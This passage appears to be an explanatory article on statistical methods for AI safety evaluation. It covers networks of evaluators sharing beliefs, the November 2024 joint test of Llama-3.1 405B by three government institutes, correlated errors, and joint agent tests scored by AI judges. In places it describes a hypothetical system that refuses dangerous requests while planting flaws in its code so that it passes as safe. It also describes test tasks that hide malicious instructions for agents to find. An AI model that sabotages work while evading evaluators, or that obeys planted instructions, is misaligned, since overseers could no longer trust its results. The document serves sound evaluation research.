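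As in the classical proof, everyone's log-odds divided by the number of rounds approach an average over the group, weighted by influence. Let w be an evaluator's influence, μ⁺ and μ⁻ its classifier's mean outputs for unsafe and safe systems, and f̄ its training average. The group will identify both kinds of system correctly if

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mu_k^-\;<\;\sum_k w_k\,\bar f_k\;<\;\sum_k w_k\,\mu_k^+$$

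The network's average output must be higher for unsafe systems than for safe ones, with the training average in between.

The condition can hold even if some classifiers are bad. Suppose three evaluators have equal influence. A's corrected outputs average 0.5 for unsafe systems and −0.5 for safe ones, and B's average 0.1 and −0.1. C's are backwards, averaging −0.2 and 0.2. Perhaps its few unsafe examples happened to be short, and it learned to treat short transcripts as unsafe. The network averages are 0.13 and −0.13, so all three evaluators, including C, learn the truth. But if C has five-sevenths of the influence and the others have one-seventh each, the averages are −0.06 and 0.06, and all three become certain of the wrong answer.

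With exact likelihood models, an evaluator with poor tests can slow the group down but cannot push it towards a false hypothesis.

### How many training examples are enough

Whether the condition holds depends on which examples the evaluators happen to draw. Bordignon, Vlaski and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Heterogeneous Data Based on Social Interactions over Graphs*, prove that it holds with a probability of at least

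$$1-2\exp\left\{-\frac{8N_{\max}}{\alpha^2\beta^2}\,(\mathcal E-\rho)^2\right\}$$

provided that 𝓔 is greater than ρ. The symbols have these meanings:

- N_max is the size of the largest training set in the group.
- α is the average of N_max/N_k, weighted by influence, where N_k is the size of evaluator k's training set. It equals 1 if all the sets are the same size.
- β is the largest log-odds, in either direction, that a classifier can give.
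- ρ is the complexity of the classifiers, meaning how well they could fit labels assigned at random. It is also weighted by influence, and typically falls with the square root of the number of examples.
- 𝓔 is larger when the categories are easier to separate. It is roughly 0.07 × (1 − R/ln 2), where R is the lowest average loss that the classifiers could achieve with unlimited examples, and ln 2 is the loss from pure guessing. (The paper prints 0.28 in this approximation, four times what its exact formula gives.)

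The chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the training sets grow. The 2020 bound added up an error term for each evaluator, so it became weaker as the group grew. The later bound uses weighted averages, so a badly trained evaluator with little influence has little effect on it. The number of evaluators does not appear in the later bound because the theorem allows for evaluators whose examples are closely related, so adding more evaluators does not by itself improve the bound.

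The bound is too loose to guide how much data to collect. Even if the complexity were zero, it would guarantee nothing with fewer than about 35 examples per evaluator, and could not reach 95% with fewer than about 185. For a small neural network with 87 inputs and tightly limited weights, the paper's complexity formula requires about 67,000 examples before the bound applies. The bound can even weaken when an evaluator gains data. If five equally influential evaluators have 100 examples each and one of them expands to 1,000, the factor N_max/α² falls from 100 to 15. This weakening is an artefact of the proof, since the evaluator could ignore the extra examples.

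For pass/fail tests, the probability that training succeeds can be calculated directly. A sensible classifier gives a higher output to whichever result was more common among the unsafe examples. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, subtracting the training average puts the dividing line midway between the two observed failure rates. Training succeeds if this line falls between the true failure rates and the classifier gives the higher output to the correct result. With ten results from each category and true rates of 30% and 10%, this happens in only about 52% of draws. In another 17%, the line falls exactly on one of the true rates, so evidence about that kind of system does not accumulate. With 100 results from each category, the probability of success is about 99.9%.

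### Experiments with images

In one simulation, classifiers needed far fewer examples than the bound suggests. Bordignon and colleagues had nine simulated agents tell handwritten zeros from ones. Each agent saw only one patch of every image, and two of the patches contained little or no information. Each agent trained a small neural network on 200 labelled images. The agents then received a stream of unlabelled images, with the digit switching every 1,000 images, and used a version of the log-linear rule that gradually discounts old evidence. One of the two agents with uninformative patches still identified the digit correctly, except briefly after each switch.

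In a harder version, the agents had smaller networks and only 40 labelled images each. Bordignon and colleagues compared the same agent with AdaBoost, a standard method that centrally takes a weighted vote of all the classifiers on each image. Over 1,000 runs, AdaBoost was more accurate on the first image, but the agent overtook it at around the fourth, and the agent's error kept falling as long as the digit stayed the same.

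The comparison favours the agents, because they accumulated evidence from successive images of the same digit while AdaBoost classified each image separately. A central classifier that accumulated evidence would have improved too. The experiment is better evidence that an agent with almost no useful data can learn from its neighbours.

### Errors after a limited number of tests

Hu, Bordignon and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Performance of Social Machine Learning Under Limited Data*, calculate how often an evaluator is wrong after S rounds of testing. Their result depends on the margin δ, the distance from the network's training average to the nearer of its two class means. If training has achieved at least this margin, the probability of error is at most

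$$\exp\left\{-\frac{(\delta S-\kappa)^2}{2\beta^2S}\right\},\qquad \kappa=\frac{8\beta\ln m}{1-\sigma}$$

for S of at least κ/δ. Here m is the number of evaluators and σ measures how slowly information spreads. For three evaluators with the half-and-quarter weights used earlier, σ is 0.25. If β is 1 and the margin is 0.2, the bound falls to 1% after about 340 rounds. With a margin of 0.1, it takes about 1,140.

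The total probability of error also includes the chance that training failed to achieve the margin, and further testing does not reduce that chance.

To test this, Hu and colleagues had nine agents distinguish T-shirts from trousers, using 200 random training sets of each size and 5,000 test runs per set. Larger training sets produced larger margins on average, and the agents' errors fell faster. The researchers also tried cats and dogs, which are much harder to tell apart. A single classifier of the type they used is right only about 65% of the time, even when it sees the whole image and trains on all 10,000 training images. The group's margins were small, but its error still fell exponentially as it saw more images from the same category.

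The network adds errors that do not come from training. Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning*, compare an evaluator that has exact models and normally distributed results to a central office that has all the raw data. Both error probabilities go to zero, but the ratio of the evaluator's to the office's approaches a constant that is usually above 1. For five evaluators in a ring, each with a divergence of 0.154 and each giving half its weight to itself and half to the next, their formula gives a ratio of about 2.2, which in effect puts the ring four rounds behind the office.

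Starting beliefs can matter more. In a group of five, the log-linear rule counts only a fifth of the evidence but all of a shared prior. If all five evaluators correctly start at odds of 9 to 1 that a system is safe, the mismatch multiplies the long-run error probability by another 40. They could avoid this mismatch by starting at the fifth root of those odds, about 1.55 to 1.

### Growing certainty or a finite score

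Bordignon and colleagues also compared their method with the uncertain likelihood ratio of Hare and colleagues. Four agents had to tell apart two normal distributions in two dimensions, with the same mean but variances of 1 and 1.5. Only one agent's observations differed between the hypotheses. Over ten runs, the average log-odds in favour of the truth levelled off under the uncertain likelihood ratio but grew linearly with classifiers. Bordignon and colleagues conclude that their method performs better because belief in the false hypothesis vanishes.

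Becoming certain faster does not mean making fewer errors. Scala and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2021 paper, point out that anyone can increase certainty faster by raising beliefs to a power. Squaring turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, but the evaluator still favours the same hypothesis and makes the same mistakes. In one of their examples, agents record only whether each measurement exceeds a threshold. By raising their beliefs to a high enough power, they become certain faster than a Bayesian office with all the original measurements, but they still make more errors. The same objection applies to choosing between arithmetic, geometric and harmonic averaging by learning speed alone. In the four-agent comparison, both methods favoured the true hypothesis.

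Even with unlimited testing, the answer from either method depends on the labelled examples. If the examples were misleading, a group using classifiers becomes as certain of the wrong answer as it would have been of the right one. The uncertain likelihood ratio can also favour the wrong hypothesis, but with few reference results its scores stay close to 1, so the evaluators can see that they know little. A group whose training had a 95% chance of success should not report much more than 95% confidence, even if its log-odds correspond to odds of a billion to one.

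If the decision is whether to release a system, that warning is a strong argument for the finite score. "Not enough evidence" may be the correct answer, and a government institute could delay the release while it looks for more reference data. Classifiers, on the other hand, can use evidence that has no simple statistical description, and they nearly always produce a verdict. An evaluator with few reference results may never get a verdict from the uncertain likelihood ratio, which is a problem if the system is already in use and somebody has to decide whether to withdraw it.

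The finite score therefore seems the better basis for clearing a new system when only a few unsafe systems are known. Evaluators can also combine the methods by using a classifier to mark each transcript as a pass or a fail, counting the marks for known systems and for the new one, and calculating the uncertain likelihood ratio from the counts. The classifier would then be one more noisy test, but the reference counts would have to come from systems it was not trained on.

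### A system unlike any of the known cases

The guarantees assume that the new system's results follow the same distribution as one of the two training categories, but the method does not check this. In each round, the log-odds of "unsafe" change on average by the network's mean output for the new system minus its mean output in training. The group becomes certain that the system is unsafe if this difference is positive, or safe if it is negative.

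If unsafe systems failed 30% of pass/fail tests in training and safe ones failed 10%, the dividing line is a 20% failure rate. The group would sensibly call a system that fails 60% of its tests unsafe, whereas the system's uncertain likelihood ratio was below 1 for both categories. But with enough tests, the group would also become certain that a system with a 21% failure rate is unsafe and that one with a 19% rate is safe.

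Transcripts are less predictable. Suppose the evaluators trained their detectors on a few systems that help with dangerous requests. A new system refuses all those requests but plants flaws in the code it writes. Its transcripts resemble those of safe systems, so the network's mean output might be 0.3 below the training average. After 50 rounds, the group would put the odds that the system is safe at about 3 million to 1. One evaluator's detector might react to the flawed code, but the other detectors' outputs could easily outweigh that detector's.

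The image experiments avoid this difficulty because each new image of a cat can show a different cat. Testing one AI system is more like taking a hundred photographs of the same cat. If the classifier mistakes that cat for a dog, more photographs won't help.

Carpentiero and colleagues let agents keep retraining their classifiers as new labelled examples arrive and gradually give old examples less weight. The probability of error then settles at a low level instead of falling to zero. This would help evaluators keep up with new kinds of unsafe behaviour, but only after someone had recognised and labelled a case.

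The evaluators could catch some unfamiliar systems earlier by setting aside some labelled systems during training and recording the network's mean output for each category. If the corrected means are 0.5 and −0.5, a new system whose log-odds rise by 0.05 or by 2 per round probably belongs to neither category. The system with the flawed code might still go undetected, since its average output could be close to that of a safe system.

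## Three government institutes testing one model, November 2024

The learning rules described so far assume that each recorded pass or fail is a fact about the system under test, but in practice it can also depend on the tester's software. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same maths test on the same model and at first got scores more than six percentage points apart because their software differed.

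### The pilot

The exercise was a proof of concept for joint testing by governments. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, released on 20 November 2024, describes it. The institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a language model that Meta had released openly that summer, and their technical staff met every week to compare results. They used three public benchmarks:

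- GSM8K consists of school-level maths word problems.
- SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension. Some of its questions have no answer in the text, which shows how readily a model makes one up.
- MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages.

All three tests measure capability, and the institutes used them to study evaluation methods. They acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning good models already scored too high for the tests to distinguish them. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are now only of historical interest as a measure of models.

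| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Their scores differed because of output parsing and token limits. A parser extracts the final answer from the model's text, and it can mark a correct answer wrong if it extracts the wrong part of the text. A token limit caps the length of the text, and a low limit can cut the model off before it reaches an answer. After the institutes debugged their code together, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

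The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0. Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples, and the UK gave basic instructions with no examples. The US also gave no examples, but it asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrote more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time tuning them. The model scored 9.4 points higher in the US test than in the UK test.

The Network describes only a US run of MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The US had written its reasoning examples in English, and Network members suggested that native speakers could help make the test fairer. An institute with such speakers might be able to run an informative test that the other institutes could not.

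### What the theory would have concluded

The GSM8K scores provide a direct test of the uncertain likelihood ratio. One institute's results can serve as reference data and another's as observations of a new system. The hypothesis is that the new system behaves like the reference system, which is true here because both institutes tested the same model.

According to OpenAI's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*, the test set has 1,319 problems. If both institutes ran all N problems and recorded a and b fails, the beta functions in the ratio reduce to binomial coefficients:

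$$\Lambda=\frac{(N+1)^2}{2N+1}\cdot\frac{\binom{N}{a}\binom{N}{b}}{\binom{2N}{a+b}}$$

The Network published percentages, so the counts below are reconstructions. For example, a score of 96.4% is consistent with either 47 or 48 failures. The calculation also treats the two institutes' results as independent, although they were not.

| Comparison | Fails | Uncertain likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
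| Singapore before correction, US | 133 and 47 or 48 | 5 to 10 in a billion |
| Singapore before correction, UK | 133 and 68 or 69 | 4 to 6 in 10,000 |
| Singapore after correction, US | 50 and 47 or 48 | 52 to 53 |
| UK, US | 68 or 69 and 47 or 48 | 6 to 8 |

Before the correction, the institutes would have concluded at any sensible threshold that Singapore had tested a different system, although the difference came from their testing setups. A failure rate depends on the model, the prompt, the parser and the token limit, so the ratio can only show that at least one of these has changed.

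Hare and colleagues assume that the members have calibrated their measurements well enough to tell the possible outcomes apart. An evaluator whose parser turns passes into fails breaks that assumption, and the evaluator cannot detect the fault from its likelihood model.

More testing would have made the error worse. If the institutes had used a tenth of the problems and seen about the same failure rates, say 13 and 5 failures out of 132, the ratio would have been about 2, and they would have had little reason to think the systems differed. With all 1,319 problems, the ratio was a few in a billion.

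Exchanging beliefs would have spread the error in Singapore's figure to all three institutes. Suppose they used the US results as reference data for "this is Llama-3.1 405B" and then tested an unlabelled copy of the model. If each repeated its published GSM8K result, their separate scores for the hypothesis would be about 55 for the US, 6 to 8 for the UK and 5 to 10 billionths for Singapore. Under the log-linear rule with equal influence, the consensus score would be between 0.01 and 0.02, and all three would reject the true hypothesis. With Singapore's corrected figure, the consensus score would be between 25 and 29.

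The comparison between the UK and the US is less clear. Their scores differ by 1.6 points, about two standard errors if the results are independent, which many researchers would call a significant difference. Yet the ratio favours the hypothesis that the systems are the same, because 3.6% and 5.2% are close on the no-data model's scale of 0 to 100%. If the institutes had assumed a rate between 0 and 20%, the ratio would fall to between 1 and 2, which is no evidence either way.

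### Sharing transcripts instead of beliefs

The institutes found the cause because, besides exchanging beliefs, they shared their code and output logs and read through the transcripts together. A group that shares only its conclusions cannot tell a faulty parser from a different model.

| What Singapore shares | What its colleagues can learn about its first GSM8K result |
|---|---|
| A score for the hypothesis | Singapore's results do not fit |
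| The number of fails | Singapore recorded about 85 more fails than the US |
| Results for each problem | Which problems only Singapore recorded as fails |
| Code, logs and transcripts | Whether the model's answers were wrong, cut off or misread |

Even the raw pass/fail outcomes would not have settled the matter here, though they would be enough for a Bayesian with exact likelihood models. The institutes could have used them to choose which answers to check, but someone still had to read them.

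Joint debugging can miss errors that all the evaluators share. Evaluators are more likely to look for a mistake in a result that stands out than in one that agrees with the others, and they may stop looking once the numbers match. The institutes' corrected results are therefore weaker evidence than three matching results from groups that had never compared code. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports discussions about registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. Both practices would make it harder to correct only the surprising figures.

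Standardising the instruments has a similar drawback. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators who want to compare results always use the same scoring criteria and graders. The Network published it under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. With a common parser, the gap on GSM8K might never have appeared. But if all three institutes had used Singapore's original settings, they might have agreed on a score of about 90%, with nothing to suggest that it was too low. A good compromise would be to use a common scoring method for the main result and have one institute rescore a sample with its own.

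Transcripts were easy to share in the pilot because the model and the tests were public. An institute that tests for dangerous abilities may be unable to share its questions, and the 2026 guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private so that developers don't train models on them. Such an institute could still run a colleague's parser on its own computers and report how many marks change.

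### Why three runs are not three independent results

Hare and colleagues' benchmark for a group multiplies the members' ratios, which requires independent observations and independent reference data. The three institutes' observations were not independent, because all of them used the same test items. A problem that is hard for the model in Washington is also hard for it in London. The US and Singapore also shared their worked examples, and by the end all three institutes had debugged their code together.

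A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that m results each have variance σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}\,\sigma^2$$

If the results are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging three of them cuts the variance to a third of a single result's. If ρ is 0.5, the variance only falls to two-thirds, the same as averaging one and a half independent results. In general, m results are equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

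| Correlation | Three runs are worth | Twenty runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 |
| 1/3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.1 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. A panel of such judges would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent ones, no matter how large it was.

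The correlation between repeated runs of a benchmark depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Miller (2024) works through a case in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between repeated answers to one question is 1/6. Two runs share only the variance between questions, so their correlation is (1/12)/(1/12 + 1/6), or 1/3. Averaging three runs leaves five-ninths of the variance of a single run, and averaging unlimited runs would still leave a third.

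The correlation may have been much higher in the pilot. One setting the institutes documented is temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so identical set-ups should give nearly identical answers. A second run then adds almost no information about the model, though it is a useful check on the equipment.

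Whether shared items count as a source of error depends on what the evaluators want to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that could have been on the list. If the institutes only wanted to know how Llama does on these 1,319 problems, the choice of problems would introduce no error. But safety evaluators usually want to know how a system will behave on requests that nobody has tested, so they need generalized accuracy.

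Averaging also cannot remove errors in the test items. OpenAI estimates that about 1.7% of the GSM8K problems contain serious errors or ambiguities, which would be about 22 in the test set. If the model lost marks on all 22 for that reason, they would account for nearly half of the failures the US recorded. Every institute that used the standard answers would have the same error, so agreement between them would not reveal it.

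### What the error bars cover

The UK and US margins on GSM8K match one standard error, calculated from the usual formula for a proportion:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For the US, the standard error is the square root of 0.964 × 0.036/1,319, or 0.5 percentage points. A 95% interval would extend about twice that far in each direction. Singapore gave no margin of error. The formula accounts for randomness in the choice of test questions and in the model's answers, but not for parser errors. Applied to Singapore's score before the correction, it would have given a standard error of 0.8 points, although that score was 6.3 points too low.

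Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two kinds of luck data noise and prediction noise. An evaluator that runs one set of questions many times and reports the spread of the scores has measured only prediction noise. If two institutes use the same questions and get the same score, that score can still be far from the model's accuracy on other questions.

The usual formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. SQuAD2.0 has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the covariances between questions in the same group. On DROP, another reading test, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. If clustering also tripled the UK and US margins on SQuAD2.0, the standard error of the difference between their scores would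 be about 1.5 points. The actual difference of 9.4 points would still be far too large to be due to chance.

When two evaluations share items, the correlation between their scores makes the average less precise but the difference more precise, because the random selection of items affects both scores and cancels out. If each score has variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ)σ². Miller and Wang both recommend comparing models question by question for this reason, and the method works equally well for comparing evaluators.

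The institutes' logs could have settled the uncertain comparison between the UK and the US on GSM8K. Suppose the UK recorded 69 fails and the US 48. If their fails overlapped only by chance, they would disagree on about 112 problems, and the difference of 21 fails would be about 2.0 standard errors. But if the UK recorded a fail on every problem that the US did, they would disagree on only 21 problems, all in the same direction, and the difference would be 4.6 standard errors. The logs would show which case is right, whereas the published percentages fit both and an exchange of beliefs would not distinguish them.

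### A term for each evaluator

Medical researchers face a similar problem when several trials of one treatment give different results. They often use a random-effects model, which gives each study its own deviation from a common average. For evaluators, the model is

$$y_i=\mu+u_i+e_i$$

Here y is evaluator i's score and μ is the average score over all the evaluators who might have run the test. The term u, with standard deviation τ, is the lasting effect of this evaluator's methods, and e is the error that its error bar describes. A larger test shrinks e but does not affect u.

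On SQuAD2.0, the three scores have a mean of 77.8 and a standard deviation of 4.7. The error bars are so small that almost all of this spread must come from the evaluators' methods, so τ is also about 4.7. The standard error of the mean is then 4.7/√3, or 2.7 points.

The pooled estimate looks much more precise if we ignore the evaluator term. If Singapore's margin was 0.4, like the UK's, the standard method of weighting each score by its precision gives 78.8 with a standard error of 0.2. Yet all three scores are more than a point away from 78.8.

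The neglected variance does not shrink as the number of questions grows. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes this point with a larger model that has terms for questions, prompts, temperatures and the models used as judges. In a simplified version, M evaluators all run the same N questions:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{MN}$$

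The first term falls only with more evaluators, and the second only with more questions. The last two terms together are the correlated-average formula again, with ρ equal to the questions' share of the variance within a run. In Messing's simulations, conventional 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that was still inaccurate.

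### What three evaluators can reveal

Three scores are enough to show that the evaluators' methods mattered, but too few to show by how much. If the evaluator effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 2.4 to 30 points. Even the lower end is several times larger than the published margins, and at the upper end evaluators' scores on this test would be almost meaningless. Ten institutes with the same spread would have given an interval of 3.2 to 8.6 points.

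The uncertainty about τ also makes the average less certain. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016) point out in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* that standard random-effects methods do not account for this. For SQuAD2.0, the usual multiplier of 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 72.5 to 83.2 for the average score. The multiplier for three observations with an unknown spread is 4.3, which gives a wider interval of 66 to 90. A prediction for a fourth institute's score would range from 54 to 101, although the maximum score is 100.

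Friede and colleagues studied trials for rare diseases, where there may be only two studies to combine, and found that Bayesian intervals worked reasonably well. These intervals start from a prior for τ that covers plausible values. The institutes could base such a prior on earlier benchmarks that several groups had run, but the result would then depend heavily on those benchmarks, since three new scores add so little information.

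The model also assumes that the evaluators' deviations are like random draws from one population, which is doubtful here because the institutes chose and documented their differences in method. In the published descriptions, the UK and Singapore prompts differ only in the four examples, and their scores are 4.2 points apart. The US changed its instructions, its tuning and the use of step-by-step reasoning together. Each institute used only one prompting strategy, so the strategy's effect on the scores cannot be separated from the institute's.

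Messing recommends treating the choice between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning as a separate design factor, because that choice can change what a test measures. Rewording the prompt seems to matter less, at least on some tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy across Messing's four prompt variants ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

The institutes could have separated the two effects if each had run all three prompting strategies. The nine scores would show how much of the spread remained when every institute used the same prompt. If little remained, they could report a score for each strategy and stop treating differences between institutes as a source of noise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports a distribution of the model's scores across different ways of optimising the test, which is a step in this direction.

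The GSM8K scores show the value of looking for a cause of disagreement before fitting a model. Correcting a software fault reduced the standard deviation of the three scores from 3.4 points to 0.9. A random-effects model of the original scores would have widened the error bars to allow for a fault that the institutes could repair.

Averaging the SQuAD2.0 scores may also be the wrong approach. If the institutes want to know what the model can do, the best valid score is more relevant than the mean, because a weak prompt reveals little about capability. For a dangerous capability, an average of 77.8 would understate what a skilled user could get from the model. If they want to know how the model performs for ordinary users, the scores from the basic prompts may be more relevant. Social learning rules assume that members are trying to answer the same question, but by using different prompts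 the institutes were partly answering different ones.

If the institutes exchanged only their estimates, they would also lose the evidence of this disagreement. Under DeGroot's rule with equal influence, all three would end at 77.8, the same as the random-effects mean. An outsider who saw only these final estimates could not tell that they had started 9.4 points apart. The institutes should therefore publish their first estimates alongside any consensus.

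## Joint tests with shared AI judges, 2025 to 2026

The maths problems in the November 2024 pilot had known answers, so a parser could mark them. In their next two joint exercises, the institutes used language models as judges, and had people check the marks, because a parser can't decide whether a reply about money laundering is acceptable or whether an AI agent handled someone's bank details safely.

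### Ten languages and one judge

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented the second exercise in Paris in February 2025 and summarised it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

Singapore ran two openly released models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages. The 699 English prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. The institutes translated these into the other nine languages, producing more than 6,000 additional prompts. A third model judged the responses, and institutes with speakers of each language then marked them by hand.

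On average, the human annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. The judge disagreed with them on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, it disagreed on 5% or less. A judge that accepted everything would have disagreed with the annotators on an average of 14.9% of the first model's responses and 26.3% of the second's.

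The judge went wrong most often when a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human annotator did not.

Before the human review, the automated results looked fairly similar across languages. Institutes that exchanged only the automated rates would have had little reason to suspect the errors in Japanese and Telugu.

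The UK also led tests of Mistral Large's hacking skills, with 800 runs of the Cybench benchmark in English and Korean and 130,000 runs of a French benchmark. This time the institutes agreed on prompts and software in advance, so they had much less work reconciling results afterwards.

### AI agents and two judges

The third exercise tested agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarised it in July 2025 in *International joint testing exercise*. Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, in January 2026.

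In the part on fraud and information leaks, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks were of three types:

- 93 were malicious requests, such as creating a fake identity.
- 38 were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction.
- 25 were harmless requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contained a password.

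Model A was a large closed model and Model B a smaller open one. Human annotators gave them these pass rates:

| Language | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57 | 24 |
| Japanese | 52 | 25 |
| French | 51 | 35 |
| Kiswahili | 51 | 20 |
| Hindi | 48 | 26 |
| Farsi | 47 | 21 |
| Korean | 40 | 20 |
| Mandarin | 39 | 27 |
| Telugu | 33 | 14 |

The rates for Japanese and Mandarin combine the published results for each type of task, and the Telugu rates are approximate. Singapore ran each task once, so every rate has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points. Model A's lead is clear in most languages, but the order of its middle five languages could easily be due to chance.

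Different institutes annotated different languages, so some of the variation may come from the annotators. When the Korean institute compared matching results, 50 passed in English but failed in Korean, and only 9 failed in English but passed in Korean. Stricter marking of the Korean results could explain part of this gap, but probably not most of it, because in the second exercise more than 80% of such mismatches came from real differences between the responses.

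An agent could fail by doing something dangerous, refusing a harmless request, or being unable to operate its tools. In Farsi, the agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it because a tool did not work. The Canadian annotators expected that as the models' skills improved, the models would become less safe in Farsi.

Two other models, C and D, served as judges. Model C disagreed with the human annotators on an average of 23% of tasks, ranging from 15% to 36% depending on the language. Model D disagreed on an average of 28%, ranging from 23% to 41%. A judge that marked every task as a fail would have disagreed on about 35%. Both judges were stricter than the annotators in Mandarin but usually more lenient in other languages, partly because they passed agents that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question.

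An overall pass rate can hide errors that cancel out. The Japanese institute published one judge's pass rates next to its own for each type of task. For the English tasks, the percentages correspond to these numbers of passes:

| Type of task | Stronger agent: human | Stronger agent: judge | Weaker agent: human | Weaker agent: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request (93) | 46 | 61 | 31 | 49 |
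| Hidden instruction (38) | 25 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Easily mishandled (25) | 17 | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| All (156) | 88 | 88 | 41 | 72 |

For the stronger agent, the judge and the annotators both counted 88 passes, although they must have disagreed on at least 30 tasks. The judge was too lenient on malicious requests and too strict on hidden instructions. For the weaker agent, the judge counted 31 too many passes. It therefore made the gap between the two agents look about a third of its real size.

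In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two other open models, E and F, on 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from Intercode, with ten attempts at each. An agent solves such a task by finding a hidden string, so scoring it doesn't require a judge. The scores still depended partly on the test environment, since the agents ran into faults in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. One attempt per task would also have been unreliable, because each model solved about half of the Intercode tasks on only some attempts.

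Higher temperatures lowered the success rate of one of the two models. Seah and colleagues name Model E in their statistical analysis but Model F in their key findings. UK AISI's summary also names Model F, but the summary and the key findings do not count as independent support for each other.

### How a judge changes the failure rate

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some real failures, and it marks some good responses as failures. If p is the true failure rate, d the share of failures that the judge detects, and a its false-alarm rate on the rest, the observed failure rate is

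$$o=p\,d+(1-p)\,a$$

Suppose a system fails 30% of its tests, and the judge detects 60% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of passes. The observed failure rate is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 21.5%.

This judge would disagree with an accurate human on 15.5% of the tests, about the lowest rate for any judge and language in the third exercise. How far off the observed failure rate is also depends on the kind of errors the judge makes. With the same 15.5% disagreement, the observed rate would be 14.5% if all the errors were missed failures and 45.5% if they were all false alarms.

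Suppose an evaluator ignores the judge's errors and keeps its usual likelihood models, 30% for "unsafe" and 10% for "safe". An observed rate of 21.5% still favours "unsafe", but the evaluator needs about 118 tests, instead of 30, to reach odds of 100 to 1. If the judge detected less than half of the failures, the evaluator would become certain that the system is safe, as with the faulty grader in the earlier example.

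The evaluator could instead use the same judge on its reference systems. A safe system that fails 10% of tests has an observed failure rate of 10.5% with this judge, so the likelihood models become 21.5% and 10.5%. These match the results the evaluator sees, so its conclusions are no longer biased. The judge's errors still make each test less informative, reducing the KL divergence from 0.154 to 0.051, and reaching odds of 100 to 1 requires about 90 tests.

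This solution works only if the judge is equally accurate on the new system and the reference systems. In the third exercise, the judges' accuracy varied with the agent being judged. On the Kiswahili fraud tasks, Model D disagreed with the annotators on 22% of Model A's results and 53% of Model B's. If the new unsafe system's failures are subtler than the reference systems' and the judge detects only 30% of them, the observed failure rate is 12.5%. After about 180 tests, the evaluator would then typically put the odds at 100 to 1 that the system is safe.

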